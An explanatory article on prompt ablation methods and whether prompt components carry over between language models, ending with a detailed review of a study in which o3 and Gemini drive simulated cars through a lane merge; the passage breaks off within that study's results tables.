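# Whether the parts of a prompt work the same way in different language models

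## The parts of a prompt, and what it means to call them biases

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation of it. A prompt that asks a single question may be one sentence long, but developers who want a model to do a job, such as writing software or steering a simulated car, usually assemble the prompt from separable parts, called prompt components. These may include a description of the situation, instructions, a record of events so far, and rules for the form of the reply. Researchers find out which components matter by removing or replacing them and measuring how the model's behaviour changes, a procedure called prompt ablation.

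A team that switches to a newer model usually keeps its old prompts, so it matters whether a finding about one model's prompt holds for another. In *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026) had two models drive simulated cars through a merge and concluded that prompt components "act as model-specific inductive biases that do not transfer". Both "inductive bias" and "transfer" can mean several things in that claim.

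### One prompt, taken apart

The invented prompt below is for a model that controls a car following another car. Every part except the worked example has a counterpart in the merging study.

| Component | Text | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Task facts | Your speed is 14 m/s. The car ahead is 20 m away and moving at 12 m/s. | The present situation |
| Instructions | Avoid collisions. Keep your distance. | Goals and preferences |
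| History | Speed of the car ahead two seconds ago: 14 m/s. One second ago: 13 m/s. | Past events |
| Previous plan | Your last plan was 0, 0, −0.2, −0.2. | The model's own last decision |
| Example | With a 10 m gap closing at 3 m/s, a good reply was −0.8, −0.8, −0.4, 0. | A sample case with an approved answer |
| Output schema | Reply with four numbers from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle), one per second. | A form that a program can read |

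The history repeats the current speed, which is already in the task facts, but it also gives past speeds. From 14, 13 and 12, a reader can work out that the car ahead is slowing by about 1 m/s every second, which no other line shows. The prompt includes the previous plan because the model keeps no memory between calls. The output schema is for the program that has to turn the reply into pedal movements.

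The division of a prompt into parts is partly a convention. Google Cloud's guide to prompt design separates instructions from constraints and lists persona and tone as further optional parts. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* recommends distinct sections for background, instructions, tools and output, but adds that exact formatting probably matters less as models improve. The model receives one long sequence of tokens, the word fragments it works with, and the developer does not fully control that sequence. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that OpenAI's server builds the final prompt from a list of items, each with a role that indicates how much weight it should have. The same text sent to two companies' models may therefore arrive in somewhat different form.

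### How a model uses it

A model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. The developer sets them in training, and they stay fixed while the model is in use, whatever the prompt contains. If a model does better after reading ten examples, the gain lasts only as long as the examples remain in the prompt.

The replies can still vary, because the model assigns a probability to each possible next token and the software draws one at random. Sampling temperature controls how likely the draw is to pick a less probable token. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the likelier token rises to about 99%, and at 2 it falls to 75%. In an example from NYU's *Effect of Temperature*, a model at 2.0 completes a sentence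 about the sky with "a really peculiar shade of chartreuse" alongside the usual blue. Experimenters used to lower the temperature to make replies more repeatable, but that option is disappearing. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* recommends leaving it at 1.0, and according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page, that newer model ignores any custom value.

A language-model agent is a model that a program calls repeatedly, acting on each reply and feeding back what happened. Anthropic defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". In Codex, the coding agent that Bolin describes, the model either gives a final answer or requests a tool, such as a command that lists files. The program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. In the car-following agent, the program would carry out the first number of the plan each second, measure the new gap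 and speeds, and write a fresh prompt. Small differences compound in both agents because each reply affects the next prompt. If a car brakes slightly later, its next prompt reports a smaller gap. After a few rounds, two runs whose instructions differed by one sentence also differ in their facts and histories.

Prompt optimisation automates the search for a better-scoring prompt without changing the model's weights. It starts from an untuned seed prompt, generates variants, runs them on test cases and keeps the ones that score well. In *Instruction Induction*, an early paper on the underlying idea, Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) proposed searching for the best plain-language description instead of fitting numerical parameters. They had models infer a written instruction from a few input-output pairs, across 24 tasks, and scored each instruction by executing it. InstructGPT, a version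 of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, reached 65.7% of human performance, compared with 9.8% for the original GPT-3. Such a search selects a prompt for its score with one particular model, so the prompt may not score well with others.

### Inductive bias

When a program learns from examples, several rules nearly always fit them equally well, so something besides the examples has to determine which rule it chooses. In machine learning, this is called a bias, with no suggestion of prejudice. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell's classic 1980 definition, quoted in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995), is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples.

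In their illustration, a learner has to work out which toy blocks stay put on a table. It sees a small blue cube that stays and a small red sphere that rolls off. "Blue blocks are stable" and "cubes are stable" both fit these observations, so the two examples can't determine which rule is right. Given a small blue sphere, a learner that favours size and colour predicts that it will stay, while a learner that uses only shape correctly predicts that it will roll.

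Gordon and desJardins distinguish representational biases, which determine what hypotheses the learner can express, from procedural biases, which determine the order in which it considers them (simplest first, for instance). Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) pointed out in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* that an unsuitable language for expressing hypotheses may make the right concept impossible to describe, and therefore to learn.

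Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, applied the idea to prompts. In one set-up, the prompt contained 16 labelled reviews, with positive film reviews marked 1 and negative restaurant reviews marked 0. The label could stand for sentiment or for topic. They then tested the models on reviews where the two rules give different labels, such as praise for a restaurant. The GPT-3 models of the time strongly favoured sentiment. An instruction to label by topic is a bias in Mitchell's sense, because the examples still fit both rules and the instruction favours one.

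### Where the word fits a prompt, and where it misleads

The instruction "Keep your distance" also fits the definition well if we extend it from generalisations to behaviour. An inductive bias is then whatever makes a system prefer one course of action over others that fit its information equally well. The car in the invented prompt could brake gently at once, or hold its speed for two seconds and then brake harder. Both plans avoid a collision. The instruction favours the gentle one without adding any fact about the road.

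Removing the history, by contrast, takes away information about the car ahead. Without the history, the model has only a gap of 20 m closing at 2 m/s, which leaves ten seconds before contact if both cars hold their speed. With it, the model can infer that the car ahead is braking and that a follower who holds speed would hit it in about 4.6 seconds. A model that brakes later without the history may therefore have the same preferences as before but less information, since a flawless reasoner would also brake later.

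Gordon and desJardins drew much the same line. They did not count background knowledge as a bias "per se", because it supplies information for choosing one. (They also widened Mitchell's definition to cover any factor that influences which hypotheses a learner defines or selects. By that definition most of a prompt is a bias, so the word no longer distinguishes one component from another.) Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, build a similar division into a formal theory, where a prompt has hard content, which limits what can be true, and a preference among the possibilities that remain. They prove that lengthening a prompt can cancel conclusions that the shorter one supported. Here, adding two past speeds to the prompt is enough to cancel the conclusion "There is no hurry to brake".

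The other components fall in between:

- A previous plan is a fact about what the model last decided, though developers mostly include it to encourage continuity, which is a preference.
- Worked examples are the very "instances" that Mitchell contrasted with bias, yet a selection that shows only early, firm braking also sets a style.
- An output schema resembles a representational bias, since a reply of four numbers cannot sound the horn.

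An instruction that seems only to set a preference may also change how the model uses its facts. In experiments on claim verification, *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) found that prompts designed to make some information more salient changed which evidence the model used. "Keep your distance" might similarly make the plan depend more on the gap and less on the speeds.

A more basic doubt comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They treat a model as holding degrees of belief in hidden concepts, such as "the speaker is a narcissist", and split the belief in Bayes's way:

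log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

On this account, prompt text acts as evidence and contributes to the likelihood ratio. Shifting the prior requires activation steering, in which researchers directly alter the model's internal activity. The prior is the natural Bayesian counterpart of an inductive bias, so prompt text would not be a bias. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the account's predicted probabilities correlated at 0.98 with observed ones on held-out data. But the prompts in those tests were lists of up to 128 examples, which are clearly evidence, and extending the result to a three-word instruction is a guess. An experimenter who observes only behaviour can also treat the model and instruction as a single system, in which the instruction is part of what makes the system favour one plan. Calling the instruction a bias is therefore defensible as a description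 of behaviour but doubtful as a description of mechanism.

Calling the parts of a prompt biases also implies that the bias is in the text, when much of it is in the model. Si and colleagues measured how far an instruction moved two GPT-3 models towards the less obvious rule, averaged over many datasets. For the version trained to follow instructions, agreement with that rule rose by 24.2 percentage points from 30.5%. For the original version, it fell by 2.4 points from 46.9%, a change small enough to be noise. Replacing the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful words moved both models in the intended direction, by 24.4 and 15.6 points. These models are long obsolete, but the results show that the text alone does not determine the size of the effect.

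### Three meanings of "does not transfer"

A component effect is one model's score on one task with the component in the prompt, minus its score without it. A claim that a component does not transfer may mean that its effect differs in size between models, that the effect reverses direction, or that the best prompt for one model is not the best for another. The invented figures below, which are percentages of trips without a collision, illustrate the differences between these three meanings.

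| Instruction in the prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 80 | 90 |
| "Keep your distance" | 80 | 90 | 82 |
| "Keep at least 30 metres away" | 88 | 84 | 75 |

When the only choice is between no instruction and "keep your distance", the instruction raises model A's score by 20 points and model B's by 10, so its effect differs in size. Everything else carries over, since both models improve and both do best with the instruction. The difference in size also depends on the scale, because the instruction halves the number of collisions for both models, from 40 to 20 for A and from 20 to 10 for B. Two models will rarely show exactly equal effects, so the claim that an effect differs in size is the weakest of the three.

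With model C the effect reverses, and the same words cost 8 points.

The stricter wording shows the remaining possibility, that two models can have different best prompts without a reversal. Both wordings help both models, but A does best with the strict wording and B with the mild one. A developer who tuned the prompt on A and then moved to B would get 84 instead of the available 90. When the only choice is whether to include one component, the models have different best prompts exactly when the component's effect reverses. With more than two candidate prompts, either can happen without the other. For example, removing a component from one prompt can help one model and hurt another, even though both would do best with the same third prompt that nobody tried.

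Developers' documentation has likely examples of each, though these are advice or practice and come without measurements. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* notes that prompt workarounds built to help earlier models read charts might no longer be needed, which would mean their effect has shrunk. Google Cloud describes a reversal in which warnings that something very bad will happen if the answer is wrong sometimes helped first-generation models, but now bring no gain and in many cases make results worse. OpenAI ships Codex with separate instruction files for different models, which is consistent with the best instructions differing between them.

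Mohammad and colleagues use the phrase in more than one way. In the abstract, they apply it to the components, and that claim would be true even if the effects differed only in size between models. In the discussion, they say that "prompt design choices" do not transfer across model families. That claim is about which prompt to use, so it needs evidence that effects reverse between models or that the best prompt differs.

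## How prompt ablation works and what it can show

An experimenter runs a prompt ablation by choosing a baseline prompt, dividing it into components, removing or replacing one of them, running the model again on the same tasks, and comparing the results. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives a small example, in which the prompt is a word problem about how many hours some workers need to finish a puzzle, with instructions to convert the units of the answer and to report a smaller number than the one calculated. The experimenters removed each part in turn, sampled five answers, and counted how many differed from the original answer.

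| Part removed | Five answers | Share changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | – |
| Puzzle size and working speeds | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20% |
| Unit conversion | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 100% |
| "Report a smaller number" | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0% |

The model can't calculate the answer without the facts of the problem, yet on these figures the facts hardly matter and the unit conversion matters most. With the facts removed, the model gave a small number of hours that happened to match its earlier answer. Testing many puzzles with different numbers would have exposed the coincidence. Five samples are also very few. If removing the last instruction really changed 45% of answers, five samples would still show no change about one time in twenty.

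### Deleting a part or replacing it

Deleting part of a prompt removes its content and also makes the prompt shorter. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), five models did 13.9% to 85% worse on maths, question answering and coding as the input grew, even though they could retrieve everything they needed. They still did worse when the extra text was only whitespace. If length has such an effect, the gain from a shorter prompt could hide the harm from deleting a useful part. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) describes the opposite mistake. Experimenters who cut text from the middle of a long input to test whether shorter inputs help often remove the answer too, so they mostly measure the effect of losing the answer.

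The usual remedy is to replace the part with irrelevant text of equal length. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) recommends random text as a standard control in studies of worked examples. Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, applied the idea to "skills", which are files of instructions that developers add to a coding agent's prompt. They tested 117 pairings of a skill with a suitable web project on four models, using no skill, the right skill, or an irrelevant skill of nearly the same length. The total effect then splits in two:

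total effect = (irrelevant skill − no skill) + (right skill − irrelevant skill)

The first bracket is the length effect and the second is the content effect. For Claude Sonnet 4, the right skill lowered the share of tasks passed within two attempts by 4.2 percentage points, 3.3 from length and 0.9 from content. For GPT-5.1, it lowered the share by 1.3 points, 0.2 from length and 1.1 from content.

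An irrelevant skill is still a set of instructions, though, and a model may try to follow them. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Yinuo Liu (2026) showed with small open models that the choice of filler matters a good deal. One model had to find a four-digit code in 32,000 tokens of text. It succeeded at least 96% of the time when the rest was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence. When the rest consisted of similar statements about other codes, some of them contradicting the right one, accuracy at such lengths fell to between 11% and 21%. Whitespace also lowered the same model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. It scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with that much whitespace. Some of the drop in accuracy that seems to come from length may therefore come from strange input, a problem an experimenter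 can guard against by trying two kinds of filler. Nearly all of these tests used models with at most 3 billion weights, so the result may not hold for large ones.

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's earlier replies in conversation histories with the word "Acknowledged", either once per reply or repeated to match the original length. On the same 264 conversations, the short version raised scores by 0.069 on a 0-to-1 scale and the long version by 0.068, so the length of the replacement made no visible difference.

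They also reran some conversations without any edit. This comparison is needed when an experimenter selects failures to repair, because some failures will become successes on a second attempt even if the prompt stays the same. In 40 selected conversations with one model, the edited histories beat the unedited reruns by about 0.36. However, reruns at a sampling temperature of 0 weren't fully repeatable. Li and colleagues took 60 conversations, chose the most influential edit to a single reply in each, and ran it three times. Only 43 of the 60 edits had an effect in the same direction in all three runs.

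### From scores to effects

The prompt-model interaction is one model's component effect minus another's. For models A and B and a component *c*, with the rest of the prompt held fixed:

interaction = (A with *c* − A without *c*) − (B with *c* − B without *c*)

In the previous section's invented figures, "keep your distance" changed the scores of models A, B and C by +20, +10 and −8 points. The interaction is therefore 10 points between A and B, and 28 between A and C. A large interaction doesn't always mean the effect reverses (effects of 40 and 12 would also differ by 28), so a report should give both effects as well as their difference.

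Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, found that the same instruction affected two open models very differently. They gave each model the sum "3+2=" after various instructions and worked examples, and divided the probability of "5" as the next token by its probability after the sum alone. On average, "Pretend you're a math expert" raised this ratio by 0.045 for Mistral-7B and lowered it by 3.057 for GPT-OSS-20B. The probability itself rose by about 2 percentage points for Mistral-7B and fell by about 67 for GPT-OSS-20B. Only the next token counted, so a model that started a sentence instead of giving the digit would have scored as badly as one that got the sum wrong.

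### Parts that stand in for each other

Suppose part A of a prompt gives the past speeds of the car ahead and part B is the sentence "The car ahead is braking". A model given either part can work out that it should slow down. Its scores might be as follows.

| Parts in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| A and B | 80 |
| B only | 79 |
| A only | 78 |
| Neither | 50 |

Removing part A lowers the score by 1 point, and removing part B lowers it by 2, but removing both lowers it by 30. An experimenter who removes one part at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters much.

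Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among its contributors, deal with this by averaging over the orders in which the parts could join the prompt. If A comes first, it adds 28 points and B then adds 2. If B comes first, it adds 29 and A then adds 1. A's value is therefore (28 + 1)/2 = 14.5 and B's is (2 + 29)/2 = 15.5, and the two sum to the full 30. With *n* parts, the value of part *i* is

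φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with *i*) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other parts, |S| is the number of parts in S, and v is the score.

A Shapley value divides credit fairly, which isn't always what a developer needs. Someone who wants to shorten this prompt would lose only 1 point by removing A, whatever A's share of the credit.

Redundancy can also make a component seem not to transfer. Suppose a second model can't work out braking from a list of speeds, so it scores 80 whenever B is present and 50 otherwise. Removing B from the full prompt lowers its score by 30 points and the first model's by 2, an interaction of 28. But adding B to the bare prompt raises the second model's score by 30 points and the first's by 29, so B has nearly the same effect in both. The models differ in what they can do with A, but someone who only removed single parts from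 the full prompt would attribute that difference to B.

Building a prompt up from nothing is also difficult because the result depends on the order in which parts are added. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) took apart an automatically found prompt that helped a small model on a reasoning test, then added its seven parts one at a time, choosing the most helpful remaining part at each step. Two of the additions lowered accuracy, but the last part added brought the largest gain, which a search that stopped at the first decline would have missed.

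### Testing every combination

A factorial design tests all combinations of parts, which means 2ᵏ prompts for *k* parts that can each be present or absent. Every run provides information about every part, and the experimenter can see how parts combine. Lauziere and colleagues ran all 8,192 combinations of ten worked examples and a choice of seven instructions or none. They fitted a regression in which each part adds a fixed amount to the score. For the two models, these amounts correlated with Shapley values at 0.97 and 0.997. However, all the prompts asked for the same sum, so the results provide little evidence about arithmetic in general.

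*More Is Not Always Better* (Ming Liu, 2026) is a factorial study of agents with five optional components: planning instructions, tool use, memory, a format for structured reasoning, and reflection, in which the model evaluates itself after each step. Liu tested all 32 subsets of these components with Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on 100 questions from each of two benchmarks. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several articles, and answers are scored from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with the correct answer. GSM8K consists of grade-school maths problems. Liu also tested larger and smaller models, for a total of 118 configurations, and repeated 16 of the main ones on HotpotQA with ten random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices.

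On HotpotQA, tool use alone averaged 0.233 over the ten seeds, against 0.177 for all five components together. On GSM8K, the best subset was tool use, structured reasoning and reflection, with 43% correct, against 24% for all five and 22% for tool use alone. The best set of parts thus depended on the task even within one model. The Shapley values on HotpotQA were:

| Component | Shapley value |
|---|---|
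| Tool use | +0.177 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 |
| Reflection | +0.004 |
| Memory | −0.016 |
| Planning | −0.029 |

The figure for tool use is hard to interpret because, as Liu points out, that component also contained the command for submitting an answer. Removing it took away both the search tool and the means of answering. A similar problem affects Liu's test of whether length explains the harm from extra components. Two real components scored 0.198, and padding of the same length scored 0.031. But prompts without tool use scored between 0 and 0.099, so the padding seems to have displaced the tool instructions. A cleaner control would keep those instructions and pad the rest.

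In the same study, adding reflection to tool use lowered the HotpotQA score of an 8-billion-parameter model by 0.072 but raised that of its 70-billion-parameter relative by 0.072, a difference of 0.144 between the two effects. Over ten seeds, the smaller model's loss was only 0.040, so the true difference is probably smaller than 0.144. The larger model used compressed weights and had only one run of 100 questions, which is too little to establish that the effect reverses between the models, though it is plausible.

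Estimates of how parts combine are even less reliable. In the first run, reflection and structured reasoning each lowered the score when added separately to tool use, but barely lowered it when added together. The combination scored 0.126 higher than the separate effects would predict, but this difference shrank to 0.045 in the ten-seed averages. Liu found that a regression with only separate effects predicted left-out configurations better than one that also included pairs of components, which fits the view that much of the apparent structure in a single run is noise.

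Full factorials soon become too large, since 15 parts would require 32,768 prompts. Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, screened 15 common instructions for maths problems with 21 prompts of three instructions each, out of 455 possible combinations. They chose the prompts so that each instruction appeared about four times. Three versions of the design, tuned on different assumptions, all identified the same two instructions as harmful to Llama 3.1 8B, namely to set up equations and to organise the information in a table. With so few prompts, each pair of instructions appears together less than once on average, so the experiment can rank instructions but provides almost no evidence about how they combine.

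### How many trials an interaction needs

Suppose that a model succeeds about half the time and an experimenter wants to detect a component effect of 10 percentage points. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect and an 80% chance of detection when there is one, known as 80% power. The number of trials needed in each cell (one model with one prompt) is approximately

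n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (sum of the cells' variances) / (difference)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two percentages. A single trial with a 50% success rate has a variance of 0.25. One component effect compares two cells, which gives 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 392 trials in each. An interaction compares four cells, and the noise from all four adds up, so it takes 7.84 × 1 / 0.01 = 784 trials in each. The total rises from 784 to 3,136.

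In practice the gap in required trials is often wider, because interactions tend to be smaller than the effects being compared. If a component helps one model by 10 points and another by 5, the interaction is 5 points. Detecting it takes 3,136 trials per cell, four times as many as a 10-point interaction would need.

Running every prompt on the same questions reduces the number of questions needed. If a component fixes the answers to 15% of questions and breaks the answers to 5%, about 150 questions, each answered once with the component and once without, are enough to detect the net gain of 10 percentage points. An agent's successive decisions within one episode don't count as separate trials, because each one affects the next. For example, if an agent driving a car makes 200 decisions before a collision, the episode counts as one outcome.

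### Reading the results

A result is conventionally called statistically significant if data at least as extreme as those observed would turn up less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. An ablation of five components on two models with two outcome measures has 20 effects to test. If none were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest protection, Bonferroni's correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

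Liu's table compares tool use alone with ten larger sets of components, using ten seeds for each. All ten larger sets scored lower on average. Six of the differences are significant at 5%, but only two are significant at 0.5%, the threshold corrected for ten comparisons. Every comparison also uses the same runs of tool use alone, so if those runs were lucky, all the other sets would look worse. Liu had already identified tool use alone as the best of 32 sets in an earlier run, and that run is one of the ten in the table. Without it, the difference between tool use alone and all five components is only just significant (p = 0.046).

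To show that a component works differently in two models, a study must test the interaction, which is the difference between the component's effects in the two models. Finding a significant effect in only one of them isn't enough. Suppose that a component raises model A's score by 10 points and model B's by 6, each with a standard error of 4. Only the first effect is significant, but the difference between the two is 4 points with a standard error of about 5.7, so chance could easily explain it.

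Yang and Fan come close to this error. They describe Sonnet 4 as distracted by length, partly because its content effect of −0.9 points is not significant, and GPT-5.1 as misled by content because its content effect is −1.1 points. Those two effects are nearly the same. The length effects, −3.3 points for Sonnet 4 and −0.2 for GPT-5.1, are better grounds for distinguishing the models, but three repeats of the Sonnet experiment without any skill varied by 4.4 points, more than the 3.1-point difference between the length effects.

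A statistically insignificant result isn't evidence that a component has no effect. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested a four-step reasoning instruction on nine models, and the confidence intervals for the change in accuracy could establish neither an improvement nor equivalence between the two prompts. To show that a component has no meaningful effect, an experimenter has to decide in advance what size of effect counts as negligible and collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

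### Ceilings, floors and the choice of scale

Removing part of a prompt can't raise a score much if it is already near its maximum, or lower it if it is zero. In *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) removed parts of a prompt for calculating the forces on beams, with 500 runs for each of three tasks.

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
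|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Without reasoning steps | 100% | 99.8% | 78.4% |
| Without format constraints | 93.6% | 97.0% | 55.6% |
| Without function examples | 2.6% | 29.6% | 62.3% |
| Without the complete example | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reasoning steps may well have helped on all three tasks, but their effect shows only on the third because the other parts of the prompt left no room for improvement on the two easier ones. At the other extreme, a prompt without the complete example scores zero, so removing anything else from it would seem to have no effect.

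Xie and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Their model solved about 83% of problems with no added instructions. When they tested their predictions on new problems, the three instructions ranked most harmful under each design lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.1 points for eight of the nine designs. The three ranked most helpful raised it by at most 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. They suggest that the gains were small because accuracy was already near its ceiling. That can't be the whole explanation, since accuracy could still have risen by about 17 points. The model may already have been doing what the helpful instructions described.

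When a strong model's score is close to the maximum and a weak model's is not, the same component will have a smaller measured effect in the strong model. Whether that counts as a difference between the models depends on the scale, as with the invented collision figures. *PRIME* (2026) reports the effect of removing an instruction to check every constraint systematically. The last column below gives the change in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures.

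| Model size | With instruction | Without | Loss in points | Loss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 83.8% | 65.4% | 18.4 | 1.0 |
| 30 billion | 94.3% | 85.2% | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| 120 billion | 96.4% | 91.8% | 4.6 | 0.9 |

The instruction's effect is four times as large in the smallest model as in the largest when measured in percentage points. In log-odds, the effect is about the same in all three models, and removing the instruction multiplies the number of failures by between 2.1 and 2.6. Percentage points show how many more tasks will fail, while log-odds account for gains being harder to make when the success rate is already high. A claim that an effect differs in size between models should therefore name its scale. This is unnecessary when a change raises one model's success rate and lowers another's, because it will do so on any scale that keeps higher rates above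 lower ones.

### When the best prompt changes by itself

Transfer can also fail because two models have different best prompts, but the best prompt may differ even between two tests of the same model. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 prompts for GSM8K and 20 for MMLU and ranked them on three open models, Mistral-7B, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B. They used five random subsets of questions at each of three sizes (50, 100 and 200). The models always chose their most probable token, so a model's ranking could change only if the questions changed.

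The overall order of the prompts was often fairly stable across subsets of questions, but the best prompt varied. With 200 GSM8K questions, Mistral's rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 between subsets, but the best prompt was the same in only two of the ten pairs of subsets. With 200 MMLU questions, the best prompt was different in each of the five subsets. At 200 questions, the correlations were higher on MMLU for Qwen but higher on GSM8K for the other two models, although Du and colleagues describe MMLU as the steadier benchmark.

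They propose choosing prompts by a cautious estimate, the average score minus a penalty for variability, instead of by the average alone. In a test on held-out subsets, the benefit was modest. The cautious estimate did better in six of 18 settings, worse in four and equally well in eight. The largest gain was for Qwen on 50 maths questions, from 22.8% to 31.2%. Most of the instability, as they note, is among prompts with similar averages, where picking the wrong one lowers the score only slightly.

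A difference in which prompt scores best is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that two models respond differently to prompts. If the top-scoring prompt for Mistral usually changes from one subset of questions to another, then Mistral and Qwen would usually have different top-scoring prompts too, even if the same prompt were truly best for both. An experimenter can check for this by splitting the questions in half and comparing how often the top-scoring prompt differs between models with how often it differs between halves for a single model. It is more informative to measure how many points a model loses when given the other model's top-scoring prompt, on questions that weren't used to choose either prompt.

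## The merging-driver experiment

Mohammad and colleagues tested whether a general-purpose language model could stand in for a human driver. Engineers who test automated vehicles in simulation need simulated road users that behave like people, but existing driver models tend to be either easy to interpret or flexible, not both. The researchers prompted OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, without training either model on driving data, and compared the results with recordings of people doing the same task. They then ran a prompt ablation.

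The study's second author had already written a master's thesis on the project, *Are base Large Language Models good human driver models?* (Mooi, 2026), which includes the full prompt and many results that the later paper leaves out. The two documents seem to describe the same runs, since most of their figures for the removals agree.

### The human drivers

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, had nine pairs of people drive simulated cars towards a point where their two lanes merged. The two drivers in a pair could not see or hear each other. Each watched both cars from above on a screen and used only the accelerator and brake, because the cars steered themselves. Neither had right of way. The cars came out of a tunnel at a set speed, and the drivers then had 50 m to settle who would go first. They were told to keep to the initial speed but avoid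 a collision. The steering wheel vibrated if they strayed from that speed, and they had to wait 20 seconds after a collision.

The experiment had 11 starting conditions, each defined by two numbers. Projected headway is how far ahead one car would be at the merge point if neither changed speed. It was never more than 4 m, which is less than the length of a car, so the cars would always collide unless a driver reacted. Relative velocity is the difference between the initial speeds, which was either zero or 0.8 m/s. Each pair drove each condition ten times, for 990 trials in total, and 28 of these ended in a collision.

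The car with more projected headway usually went first. For a given headway, however, the faster car usually went second, because drivers tended to let the car in front go. A faster car that would only draw level with the slower one at the merge point must come out of the tunnel behind it. Drivers also held the pedal steady for a while and then moved it abruptly, so a graph of their speed consists of nearly straight lines with sharp corners.

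### The simulated drivers and their prompt

Mohammad and colleagues recreated the 11 conditions and put a separate copy of the same model in charge of each car. Once per simulated second, the program sent each copy a prompt describing the situation from its car's perspective. The model replied with a letter for "merge" or "yield", two or three sentences of explanation, and 20 numbers that set the car's acceleration for the next four seconds. The simulator applied the first five numbers, which covered one second, before the next prompt. If the simulator couldn't read a reply, it continued with the last valid plan. The sampling temperature was always 1.0.

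| Part of the prompt | Content | Removed in the ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Observations and context | Type of road, car length, distances, both speeds | Never |
| History | The car's own accelerations and the other car's speeds over the last two seconds | As a whole |
| Previous plan | The accelerations planned at the last call | As a whole |
| Behavioural instructions | Avoid collisions; be human-like; keep your distance and take no risks; keep reassessing | One at a time |
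| Tactical plan | Choose between merging and yielding before planning accelerations | As a whole |
| Output schema | Letter, explanation, list of numbers | Never |

This makes seven removals, each from an otherwise complete prompt. The text that Mooi prints shows that some of them took out more than the table suggests or left related instructions behind. After the previous plan was removed, the prompt still included an instruction to reconsider the strategy "based on your previously planned output", which was now missing. Removing the history also removed a request to anticipate the other car's actions. Removing the tactical plan deleted a paragraph of step-by-step reasoning instructions, but the output schema still required the model to begin with the letter for merging or yielding, so it still had to choose between them. If a removal affected o3 and Gemini differently, this may be partly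 because of how they handled the leftover instructions.

To save resources, Mooi developed the prompt on GPT-4.1 rather than on either of the models in the study. He added candidate parts one at a time to a minimal version and combined those that seemed useful. He then used the resulting prompt with o3, and ran it on Gemini to see whether the findings would carry over.

### Behaviour with the full prompt

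With nothing removed, each model drove 110 trials.

| | Humans | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials ending in a collision | 2.83% | 0% | 25.45% |
| Average gap at the merge point | 3.85 m | 9.28 m | 3.84 m |
| Average deviation from initial speed | 0.66 m/s | 1.34 m/s | 0.70 m/s |
| Trials in which both drivers contributed | 53.0% | 94.5% | 42.7% |

The last row gives the joint-contribution rate, the share of trials in which both cars deviated from their initial speed by a root mean square of at least 0.5 m/s. Like the average gap, it excludes trials that ended in a collision. Gemini's average gap is almost exactly the same as the human one, yet its cars collided nine times as often, so a model can match the human average and still drive very unrealistically.

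Mohammad and colleagues also scored the models on five qualitative indicators of human-like driving:

- A car is more likely to merge first if it has more projected headway.
- It is less likely to merge first if it is the faster car.
- The gap at the merge point grows with projected headway.
- The gap does not depend on relative velocity.
- Speed changes in nearly straight lines.

Both models met four of the five indicators and failed on relative velocity. A logistic regression tested the first two indicators. It expresses the log-odds that the left car goes first as a constant, plus one coefficient times that car's headway advantage, plus another times its speed advantage.

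| | Humans | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −0.30 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Projected headway (per metre) | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.50 |
| Relative velocity (per m/s) | −3.30 | −0.57 | 2.12 |

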